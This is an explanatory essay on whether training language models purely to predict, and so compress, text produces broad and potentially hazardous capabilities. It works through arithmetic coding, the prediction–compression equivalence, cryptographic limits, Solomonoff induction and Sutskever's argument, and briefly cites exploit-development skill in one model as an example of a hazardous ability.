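# Does Optimizing for Compression Alone Produce Broad and Hazardous Capabilities?

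## The question and the argument behind it

Lossless compression, the kind used in zip files, stores data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training with a long stage in which one number measures success. That number is in effect the size of the training text when compressed with the model's help, so a better model produces a smaller file. It does not separately measure skill at programming or mathematics, yet models that have been through only this stage can write working programs and solve mathematics problems.

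The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its V4.1-Flash model at this point, before any further training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model solved 93.0% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, 61.1% of the harder competition problems in MATH, and 79.4% of the short Python tasks in HumanEval. *No Second Run* (2026) reports nearly the same figures for a much smaller model, 92.8% on GSM8K and 78.8% on HumanEval. These tests are easy by the standards of late 2026, but solving them is still very different from making files smaller.

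OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed a puzzle about unsupervised learning in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, developers optimize one objective but care about a different one, and somehow optimizing the first helps with the second. If this produces abilities people want, it may also produce dangerous ones, and anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities would want to know that in advance.

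### From file size to training loss

Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, divides every compressor into a model, which estimates how likely each symbol is, and a coder, which gives likely symbols short codes. Morse code, which was designed by hand, gives the common letters E and T the shortest signals and the rare letters Q and Z some of the longest. The ideal code length for a symbol of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a symbol with probability 1/1024 takes 10. The average of this length over a source's output is the source's entropy, and no lossless code can have a shorter average length. For digits that are independent and equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits per digit. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, but Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter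 and estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as Mahoney recounts in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

No lossless compressor can shorten every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a method that shortened every n-bit string would have to give two of them the same code, and no program could tell which one to restore. A compressor therefore succeeds only on data with regularities it can exploit, so the choice of data matters.

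A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The code length of a text X, made up of tokens x₁ to x_T, is the sum of what each token costs:

$$L(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, 6 in all, and arithmetic coding can use such probabilities to produce a real file of almost exactly the computed length. The loss is the average code length per token, here 2 bits. (Software usually computes it with natural logarithms, which changes it only by a constant factor.) Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes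 ordinary language-model training as having a "maximum-compression objective".

Different models split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not comparable. Bits per byte makes them comparable by dividing the code length by the size of the original text in bytes. If the three tokens above spelled out 12 bytes of text, the model used half a bit per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured English news articles from 2026 this way. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte, and Qwen3-14B, an open language model released a year before the articles appeared, needed 0.60.

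During pretraining, a model learns only to predict its data, and the result is called a base model. Post-training follows. For DeepSeek, this meant imitating good answers, then reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for success), then learning from other models' judgments of its output. None of these steps aims at compressing general text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, leave post-trained models out of their main comparison because a model tuned to answer queries no longer predicts arbitrary text and so is no longer a general-purpose compressor.

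### Three meanings of compression

The argument from compression to danger concerns lossless encoding, where the code length can be measured to the bit. People also say that a model "compresses" its training data when they mean that its weights hold a lossy summary. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, which has roughly 750 billion parameters, on 45 trillion tokens, or about sixty tokens per parameter. Even if many of those tokens were repeats, the weights could hardly store all of the text word for word. Engineers also use "compression" to mean making a model itself smaller, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits.

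All of these senses of compression appear in DeepSeek's own report. The "KV cache compression" in its subtitle belongs with the engineering sense, although it shrinks the model's working memory of a conversation rather than its weights. The phrase "visual knowledge compression", in a passage on images, refers to lossy summary. DeepSeek also compares its base models by bits per byte on internal documents and code, which is a measure of lossless compression, though the report doesn't use the word there.

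The lossy summary and the lossless code are related. Marcus Hutter, a researcher who sponsors a contest for compressing Wikipedia text, points out in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a table of its errors. A language model used as a compressor works in much the same way, since its weights supply the guesses and the code carries whatever the guesses left uncertain. A better summary should then mean a shorter code, but only the code has an exact length. Judging a summary directly would require human readers, which is one reason Mahoney gives for basing his benchmark on lossless compression.

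### What "alone" could mean

Whether compression "alone" produces broad ability depends a good deal on what the word excludes.

"Alone" might mean without any other training objective. DeepSeek's base model almost meets that standard. Its pretraining loss included a small extra term, with a weight of 0.0001, that spreads work evenly among the model's internal sub-networks. The part that processes images had also been trained separately beforehand to match pictures with captions, which is not next-token prediction. These departures seem minor for text and code.

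A stricter reading of "compression alone" would exclude any deliberate choice of data, and real models don't come close to meeting it. DeepSeek removed machine-written text that added little information, added recent code from open-source projects, had experts in various fields define what counts as good data, and collected recordings of computer use to improve the model's later work as an agent. The objective would have been the same formula if the data had been weather records or random noise. So when a base model programs well, it is partly because people wanted it to program and chose the text accordingly.

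The last reading excludes later training and tools, such as a terminal in which the model can run commands. This exclusion matters more each year. The International AI Safety Report finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's news account, *AI Safety Report 2026*. DeepSeek describes its own post-training as a way to "elicit" reasoning and agentic abilities, which suggests that the model already had them, but its report also credits new training tasks with extending them. How much danger can be traced back to compression depends largely on whether post-training mainly elicits existing abilities or extends them.

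For most purposes, the useful case to consider is the intermediate one, in which a model is trained with a single predictive objective on a large, deliberately assembled collection of human text and code, with no further training afterwards.

### Capabilities, hazards and spillover

General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including tasks that the training objective does not specify. DeepSeek's base model, for example, solves word problems and, with the same weights, correctly answers 74.1% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is a more demanding standard than exam performance, because an exam does not require the model to act.

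A hazardous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, provides a clear example. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by its skill at turning software flaws into working pieces of an attack and joining those pieces into a complete one, more than by its skill at finding the flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for this kind of ability by having models attack simulated networks. It allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so even a careful test may understate what a model can do.

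Spillover is an ability gained in a domain that neither the objective nor the data targeted. Delétang and colleagues found a harmless instance in Chinchilla, a language model whose training data was mainly text. Used as a compressor, it reduced small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, where PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%. It also beat FLAC, a format designed for audio, on recorded speech, by 16.4% to 30.3%. (These figures leave out the size of the model.)

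### The argument in six steps

The link between compression and intelligence is older than modern language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it to Shannon's coding theory of 1948 and to Jorma Rissanen's work in the 1970s on learning as the search for short descriptions. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney claimed that compressing text optimally is harder than passing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation. He concluded that a compression ratio could serve as a test for AI. Hutter holds that whoever compresses better predicts better, and that predicting one's surroundings well is key to acting well in them. Sutskever argues that a good enough compressor will use patterns in one body of data to shorten another.

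All three were explaining where ability comes from. To reach danger, the argument needs two further steps, and the whole then runs as follows.

1. Compressing data and predicting it are the same task.
2. To predict rich data well, a system must model whatever produced the data.
3. Real training finds such models, so better compression goes with wider ability.
4. That ability reaches beyond the training data.
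5. Wide ability includes hazardous ability.
6. Safety evaluators should therefore expect hazards from a compression objective, even when nobody aimed at any.

Hutter illustrates step 2 with two sentences from a Wikipedia article on web markup, from which he deletes twelve words. Someone matching patterns without knowing English could guess that the last two gaps, just before "documents" in the second sentence, hold "HTML" and "XML", because those words precede "documents" in the first. A reader of English can fill in a verb in the right form, but only someone who knows markup languages can supply "SGML". Each gain in understanding makes another word predictable, which saves bits.

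The six steps rest on different kinds of support and attract different kinds of doubt. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics of step 1. The disagreement is over what to include in the compressed size, since a receiver needs the model as well as the file to decode anything. Greene used Qwen3-14B to compress one megabyte of news to 0.60 bits per byte, but the figure rose to about 112,000 when he included the model's fourteen gigabytes of weights. The weights add less per byte as the amount of text grows.

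The problem with step 2 is the word "must". Surface statistics may compress text further than Hutter's example suggests, or understanding may save only a small share of the bits. Mahoney notes that the Wikipedia file in his benchmark contains user IDs, which are hard to compress and have little to do with intelligence. He also left open whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text, which later systems have shown is possible.

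Step 3 is an empirical claim about actual models. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that models needing fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95. A sceptic will ask whether better compression causes the ability or only accompanies it, and whether the correlation would hold for poorly trained models or for text not chosen to match the tests.

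Sutskever raised the best-known doubt about step 4. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The International AI Safety Report likewise describes systems that excel at complex work but fail to count the objects in a picture.

The dispute over step 5 is about whether hazardous skill comes with general skill or needs separate training. Mythos Preview has become a test case. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a different guess, that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks and that this produced most of the improvement. Only the first account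 would make the skill a case of spillover, and neither attributes it to text prediction alone.

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that step 6 helps evaluators much. It implies that they should expect hazards, but not which hazards or at what level of compression. It also leaves open whether a base model that only continues text is dangerous before someone gives it tools and a goal.

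## How prediction and compression convert into each other

The claim that compressing data and predicting it are the same task implies that a predictor can be turned into a compressor and a compressor into a predictor. Engineers have known since the 1970s how to turn any predictor into a compressor with almost no loss. Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder, and a theorem first made clear in October 2026 which property of a compressor guarantees that the conversion works.

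### From a predictor to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. For example, the message might be ABC, from an alphabet of just those three letters. If the model gives A a probability of 0.5 as the first letter, B 0.25 after A, and C 0.8 after AB, the probability of the whole message is the product of these, 0.1. Its ideal code length is therefore log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The letters contribute 1, 2 and 0.32 bits.

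The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters, in alphabetical order, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the letter that occurred and divides that share again, using the model's probabilities for the next letter.

| Letters so far | Probabilities of A, B, C | Next letter | Interval kept | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
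| none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | B | 0.3 to 0.425 | 0.125 |
| AB | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | C | 0.325 to 0.425 | 0.1 |

Each step multiplies the interval's width by the probability of one letter, so the final width equals the probability of the message. A likely message ends up with a wide interval, and specifying a number inside a wide interval takes few digits.

The encoder points to a stretch of the range in binary. The bit 0 stands for the lower half, 01 for the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5, and each further bit halves the stretch. To identify ABC, the encoder needs a stretch that fits entirely inside 0.325 to 0.425. Four-bit stretches are 0.0625 wide, which is narrow enough, but they start at fixed points and none fits. Five bits are enough, since 01100 covers 0.375 to 0.40625.

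In general, the encoder can round the ideal length up to a whole number of bits, add one, and keep that many binary digits of the interval's midpoint. In this example, it keeps 4 + 1 = 5 digits. Rounding up adds less than one bit and the extra digit adds one, so the overhead is less than 2 bits for a message of any length.

The decoder runs the same model and repeats the same divisions. It reads 01100 as the binary fraction for 0.375, which falls in A's share of the full interval, then in B's share of A's interval, then in C's share of B's. It also needs to know where to stop, which an end-of-text symbol can mark. The sender and receiver must have identical models, and these code lengths don't include the model's size.

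Rounding up to a whole number of bits once per message, rather than once per letter, saves a lot of space when the model predicts well. A text of 1,000 letters, each with a probability of 0.8, has an ideal length of about 322 bits, and arithmetic coding needs 323. A code that gave each letter its own string of bits would need at least 1,000, because no string is shorter than one bit. Real programs use 32- or 64-bit arithmetic instead of exact fractions, and Delétang and colleagues note that the error is negligible. Coding fails, however, if the model gives zero probability to something that then happens, because that outcome's share of the interval has no width and no code can identify it.

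### Why training loss is file size

The worked example covers one message. For the average over many texts, let D be the distribution that the texts really come from and M the distribution that the model assigns to them. The expected code length then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{code length}] \le H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, M) + 2$$

where H(D) is the entropy of the data and

$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, M) = \sum_x D(x) \log_2 \frac{D(x)}{M(x)}$$

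is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that the model's errors cost. It is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The entropy and the divergence add up to the cross-entropy, which is the expected loss that pretraining minimizes, summed over the text.

For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.971 bits per toss. Encoding the tosses with a model that treats the coin as fair takes 1 bit per toss, so the model's error adds 0.029 bits. A model that has the bias backwards, with tails at 60%, takes 1.088 bits per toss, so its error adds 0.117 bits.

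Training can't change the entropy, which is a property of the data, so the target for the loss is the entropy rather than zero. Training can only reduce the divergence. Every drop in expected loss therefore means that the model's distribution has moved closer to the real one, by that measure, and that the average compressed file has shrunk by the same number of bits. The 2 bits of overhead hardly matter, since a megabyte of news takes up about 600,000 bits at the rate Greene measured for Qwen3-14B. But because the exact entropy of English is unknown, we can't tell how much of that total comes from the unpredictability of the news and how much from the model's errors, so it is hard to say how far a good model still is from the real distribution.

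Changing only the model can make the compressed file much smaller. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot answers using a language model with arithmetic coding. Adding small sets of extra weights trained on text from the relevant domain roughly halved the compressed size. The coder was already close to optimal, so the saving had to come from better probabilities.

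### Making a compressor write

Any compressor implies a set of probabilities, whether or not its designer had any in mind. One can read the code-length formula backwards and assign a text with a compressed length of ℓ bits the probability 2^−ℓ. The implied probability of a symbol b after a text x is then

$$p(b \mid x) = 2^{\,\ell(x) - \ell(xb)}$$

after rescaling so that the options sum to 1. Continuations that add few bits count as likely. If adding "e" makes the file 2 bits longer and adding "q" makes it 9 bits longer, "e" is 2⁷, or 128, times as likely. Drawing a symbol with these odds, appending it and repeating the process produces new text.

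Delétang and colleagues gave gzip 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords and used it to generate the next 100. One sample began "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof Lo". Given the same passage, Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences about life peers and their titles.

Part of the trouble, as Barry (2026) points out in *Can gzip be a language model?*, is that gzip reports size in whole bytes, so adding one letter often leaves the size unchanged and many candidates tie. When the size does change, it changes by at least 8 bits, which the formula turns into a factor of 256, so the implied probabilities are extremely coarse. One letter is also too short a step to show the benefit of a repeat. Gzip shortens text by finding repeats within the last 32 kilobytes and replacing each with a pointer to the earlier copy. This saves space only once enough of a familiar phrase is there to copy,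 and a procedure that picks one letter at a time rarely gets that far.

Barry's own program looks further ahead, using a beam search. It extends each of the most compressible partial continuations by every byte that occurs in a sample text, discards all but the best results, and commits only after scoring a whole span. With Shakespeare as the sample text, it produced speakers' names in capitals on their own lines, followed by lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Barry also had to limit how much of the program's recent output gzip could use. Pointers to nearby text take fewer bits than pointers to distant text, so the most compressible continuation was often an endless copy of what the program had just written.

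This is much better than jumbled letters, but the writing is still poor, partly because of the conversion and partly because of gzip itself. A smarter search won't turn gzip into a good language model, because gzip exploits little regularity besides repeats. By Greene's measurements on news articles, even a perfect conversion would give a predictor about 2.4 bits per byte worse than Qwen3-14B.

### Compressors that preserve order

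The conversion has a more general flaw that affects good compressors too. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the implied odds between two symbols are always a power of two. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the true odds are 1.5 to 1, but the closest odds the formula can give are 2 to 1. This error adds about 0.014 bits per toss, or about 14,000 bits over a million tosses, whereas arithmetic coding adds no more than 2 bits in total. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use this coin to explain why a better conversion must consider complete texts instead of one symbol at a time.

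Their method works for any monotone compressor, their term for one that preserves order. If one text comes before another alphabetically, its code comes first too. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the intervals alphabetically. In the example above, every message that begins with A gets a number below 0.5, and every message that begins with B gets a higher one.

Mazor and colleagues prove that efficient next-token predictors and efficient order-preserving compressors are equivalent to within 2 bits. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Both directions hold for any gap δ, measured in bits over a complete text:

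- A predictor whose expected loss is within δ bits of the entropy yields an order-preserving compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits of it.
- An order-preserving compressor whose expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy yields a predictor whose expected loss is within the same δ bits.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The encoder must compute where the message's interval starts, which is the total probability of all messages that come earlier in alphabetical order. There are far too many of these to list, but the encoder can add them up in groups, according to where they first differ from the message. For ABC, no earlier message differs at the first letter. Messages that begin AA contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and ABA and ABB together contribute 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025. The total is 0.325, as in the table. The work grows only with the length of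 the message and the size of the alphabet.

The construction from compressor to predictor begins by decoding random bits. Toss a fair coin to produce a long string of bits, read it from the left until the bits so far form a valid code, and output the text that this code stands for. A text with a code of k bits comes up with a probability of at least 2^−k, because that is the chance that the string begins with its code. So if a model assigns each text the probability that this procedure would output it, its loss on a text is never more than the length of the text's code. (Some strings may contain no valid code. The procedure then outputs a neighbouring text in the dictionary, which can only raise that text's probability.)

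Decoding random strings generates whole texts, but a predictor must also state the probability of each next token. This requires counting the random strings that decode to texts with a given beginning. They are easy to count if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, because texts with the same beginning are next to each other in that order, so the strings that decode to them form one unbroken block. Binary search, which halves the range of candidates at every step, finds the two ends of the block. With strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about 1,000 trial decodings per end, whereas decoding every string would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The block's share of all strings is the probability of that beginning. Dividing the share for "the cat" by the share for "the" gives the probability of "cat" after "the".

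If the compressor scrambles the order, the strings that decode to texts beginning with "the cat" may be scattered, and counting them may be impractical.

### Data that compresses well but resists prediction

Whether the need for order can be avoided depends on a question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse on typical inputs. For example, a website can store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash from the password, but recovering a well-chosen password from its hash should be practically impossible.

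In a file where each line contains a hash followed by the password that produced it, a compressor that looks at a whole line can store only the password, since the decompressor can recompute the hash. A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the hash first, so it can't use the password to predict the hash. Those bits look random, so the predictor needs close to one bit of code for each bit of the hash.

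The proof by Mazor and colleagues uses a cleaner version of this. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Suppose each text consists of 2,000 generated bits followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced them. Storing only the seed takes 1,000 bits, which equals the entropy, so this compressor is optimal, and both compression and decompression are fast. But an efficient predictor must have a loss of about 2,000 bits on the generated part alone, because a predictor that did noticeably better could be used to distinguish the output from true randomness. For seeds of n bits, the excess loss approaches n or more as n grows, so no constant allowance like the 2 bits of arithmetic coding can cover it.

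The text is hard to predict because the seed comes after the scrambled bits. If the seed came first, a predictor would need 1,000 bits for the seed and could then compute the rest with certainty. The optimal compressor also doesn't preserve dictionary order, because it sorts texts by their seeds rather than by their scrambled bits.

Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If one-way functions did not exist, even in a slightly weaker form, then any efficient compressor for efficiently generated data could be converted into an efficient predictor that is nearly as good, whether or not the compressor preserved order. The conversion would add only a small statistical error. Prediction and compression would therefore be more fully equivalent if cryptography were broken.

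Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his complexity theory blog, is 96% confident that P and NP differ. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture about hard problems, then raised it by a point in November when both companies proved a related algebraic conjecture. Confidence in one-way functions should be somewhat lower, since they require more than P ≠ NP, but a single secure function would be enough. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, writes that few people expect mathematical breakthroughs to threaten the common hash function SHA-256, which has little structure to exploit. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat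 cryptography?*, also considers hash functions more resistant to AI than lattices, which are highly patterned and which Anthropic recently found a theoretical attack on. His company builds on hash functions.

The separation probably matters little in practice for ordinary text. Some web pages list hashes before passwords, or large numbers before their prime factors, but such pages can hardly make up much of a training set. Mazor and colleagues suggest that the need for order explains why predictors built from compressors have performed so badly. That seems too strong for gzip, whose whole-byte sizes and reliance on repeats already explain most of the failure.

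### An equivalence between objectives

The argument from compression to danger depends mainly on the easy direction, from prediction to compression. Developers train predictors, and arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, whether or not one-way functions exist. Hutter's broader claim, that whoever compresses better also predicts better, is a theorem for order-preserving compressors, but it fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist.

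Even in the easy direction, the result equates two objectives but doesn't specify how a system meets them. A table of letter frequencies is a predictor, and with a coder attached it is a weak compressor. Memorized phrases, grammar rules and chains of reasoning all produce the same compressed file if they lead to the same probabilities. The mathematics doesn't require a system with low loss to reason, so any argument that such a system reasons must rest on facts about the data and training.

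A model with low loss can still write badly, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model could follow the true distribution of documents nine times out of ten and otherwise produce gibberish. It would give every real document at least 0.9 times its true probability, so it would need at most log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, extra bits per document. That difference is too small to notice in the size of a compressed file, but anyone who generated ten documents would probably see some gibberish.

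We also can't infer from this result whether a model has goals. When a language model is used to compress a file, the coder looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so the model doesn't choose anything. A chatbot samples a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, but that is a separate step, and the code-length formula has no term for what happens in the world afterwards. A network trained on this formula might still come to pursue goals, but we would have to study the network to find out.

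## Why an ideal compressor would be generally capable, and what limited computation changes

The second step in the argument from compression to danger is that predicting rich data requires a model of whatever produced it. The best theoretical support comes from an imaginary compressor with unlimited time and memory, which would provably learn to predict any source that a computer can simulate. Real learners have limited computation, which changes how much they learn and what they learn.

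### The shortest program that prints the data

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs x and stops:

$$K(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a universal machine, which can run any program. A trillion zeros have very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because hardly any such records can be printed by a much shorter program. The first trillion binary digits of π look just as irregular, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is low.

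The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the limit of lossless compression. Attaching the decompressor to a compressed file of x makes a program that outputs x, so K(x) is at most the size of the file plus the size of the decompressor, up to a small constant.

K(x) depends on the machine, or in practice on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other, and this length is the same for every string.

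No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can show that a string is compressible by compressing it, but there is no general way to show that it can't be compressed further.

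### Predicting with every program at once

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of this field, worked out how to predict with short programs. His method uses every program that fits the data so far, not just the shortest, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The total weight of a string s is

$$M(s) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ starts with } s} 2^{-|p|}$$

M(s) is the probability that the machine's output begins with s when coin tosses supply the program. After s, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(s1) / (M(s0) + M(s1)).

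*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates why shorter programs should count for more. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which continues with 10. It also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. If the program for the polynomial is 40 bits longer, its weight is about a trillion times smaller, so Solomonoff's predictor strongly favours 10. If the next number turned out to be 58, the simpler program would no longer fit and drop out of the sum.

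Now suppose that the data come from some source μ whose probabilities a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. That program is part of the mixture, so M gives every string at least 2^−K(μ) times its true probability, up to a constant factor. In terms of code length, encoding the data with M instead of the true probabilities costs at most K(μ) extra bits plus a constant. This holds however long the data are. The extra bits are the sum of the predictor's errors at each step, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a standard inequality converts each of these into a squared difference between probabilities. The result is a bound that Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, credits to Solomonoff:

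$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347, ignoring the constant. The total expected squared error therefore stays below 347 even if the sequence never ends. Over the first million bits, the average squared error is at most 0.000347, or a typical error of less than two percentage points. Over the whole infinite sequence, errors of ten percentage points or more occur at fewer than 35,000 positions on average.

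The bound depends on how long the source's program is but not on what the program does. The program could add numbers, play chess or simulate planets, and the same predictor would learn to match it without anyone specifying the subject. An ideal compressor is generally capable in this sense. But the predictor only learns to match the source, so if people who make arithmetic mistakes wrote the data, it will predict their mistakes.

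The bound allows for random data, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Guarantees are weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 00, for example, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits may follow no computable law. Earlier work showed that the predictor's error on the repeated bits shrinks to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for some partial patterns the errors still add up without limit. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that computes the pattern, so it gives no practical guarantee for a program of 1,000 bits.

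### Sutskever's argument from shared structure

In his 2023 talk at the Simons Institute, Sutskever used ideal compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data helps with a task that the training objective doesn't specify. Let X be a large collection of text and Y a small dataset for the task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Suppose X and Y compress to 1,000,000 and 10,000 bits separately, but a good compressor can fit both together into 1,006,000 bits. The 4,000 bits saved come from structure that X and Y share. After compressing X, the compressor encodes Y in 6,000 bits instead of 10,000, which means it has become better at predicting Y.

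Sutskever measures success by regret, meaning how much more help someone with a better algorithm could have got from X. The ideal is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X. Nothing can beat it by more than a constant. But it isn't computable, and in 2023 networks had no good way to take an entire training set as input. Sutskever's way around the second problem is to compress everything together. Yegon Kim, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, writes out the identity behind this step:

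$$K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X) + O(\log K(X, Y))$$

Mathematicians call this symmetry of information. Apart from a logarithmic term, the shortest joint description of X and Y is no longer than the shortest description of X plus the shortest description of Y given X. Joint compression is also easy to set up in practice. The training loss is a sum over examples, so a developer only has to add more examples. Kim now thinks the argument doesn't need K(Y|X), because applying Solomonoff's method to the combined data gives the same conclusion.

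Sutskever connects the ideal compressor to practice by treating a neural network as a small computer and its training as a search over the programs it can run. Larger networks should then come closer to the ideal. The Decoder reported that his evidence was iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As its pixel predictions improved, its internal representations became more useful for classifying images. Sutskever acknowledged that iGPT didn't quite match the best unsupervised methods of its day on ImageNet, a standard image collection.

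Low regret doesn't guarantee that X is useful for Y. If X consists of coin tosses, a perfect compressor has zero regret even though it learns nothing from X that helps with Y. In the argument about danger, Y would be a hazardous task. Sutskever's reasoning gives grounds to expect the training data to help with that task only to the extent that they share structure with it.

### What an agent needs besides prediction

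Hutter's theory of general intelligence includes Solomonoff's predictor as one component. Legg and Hutter turn the informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Simpler environments count for more, by the same rule that gives shorter programs more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low by this definition because it can only play chess.

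Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weighted as in Solomonoff's mixture. It predicts the results of each course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes AIXI as Solomonoff induction combined with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational decisions. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) presents it as an extension of Solomonoff's theory from passive observation to action.

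So the theory adds a reward, which makes some outcomes better than others, and a planner, which looks for actions that lead to them. Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show the difference a planner makes. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting, even if it correctly predicts what each action leads to. Legg and Hutter fix this by having the agent add up its next two predicted rewards.

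They also reject an old definition of intelligence as knowledge, since by that standard a library might count as intelligent. Their own definition requires an agent to use its knowledge for some purpose. AIXI therefore can't show that compression alone produces a capable agent, although it does suggest that an excellent predictor would supply much of what such an agent needs. (Some people argue that Solomonoff's predictor could itself be manipulated by agents inside the programs it considers.)

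### Why real training falls short of the ideal

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity. A program can approximate it by running more candidate programs for longer, but there is generally no way to compute how close the approximation is. One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a reasonable time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the theory under such limits. If an efficient predictor could come close to the ideal on all efficiently generated data, one-way functions, which cryptography depends on, would not exist. So if cryptography is secure, no practical training method can produce such a predictor. A predictor might still come close on ordinary text, but Goldberg and colleagues say that existing theorems don't yet give guarantees for concrete language models.

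Time limits also undermine the identity in Sutskever's argument. Let Y be a random 1,000-bit password and X a 1,000-bit hash of Y. A fast program can produce both from the 1,000 bits of Y. But a fast program given only X can't recover Y, and may need nearly 1,000 more bits to specify it. Describing X and then Y could therefore take about twice as many bits as describing them together. Goldberg and colleagues explain that whether various time-limited forms of the identity hold is tied to the P versus NP question and to one-way functions.

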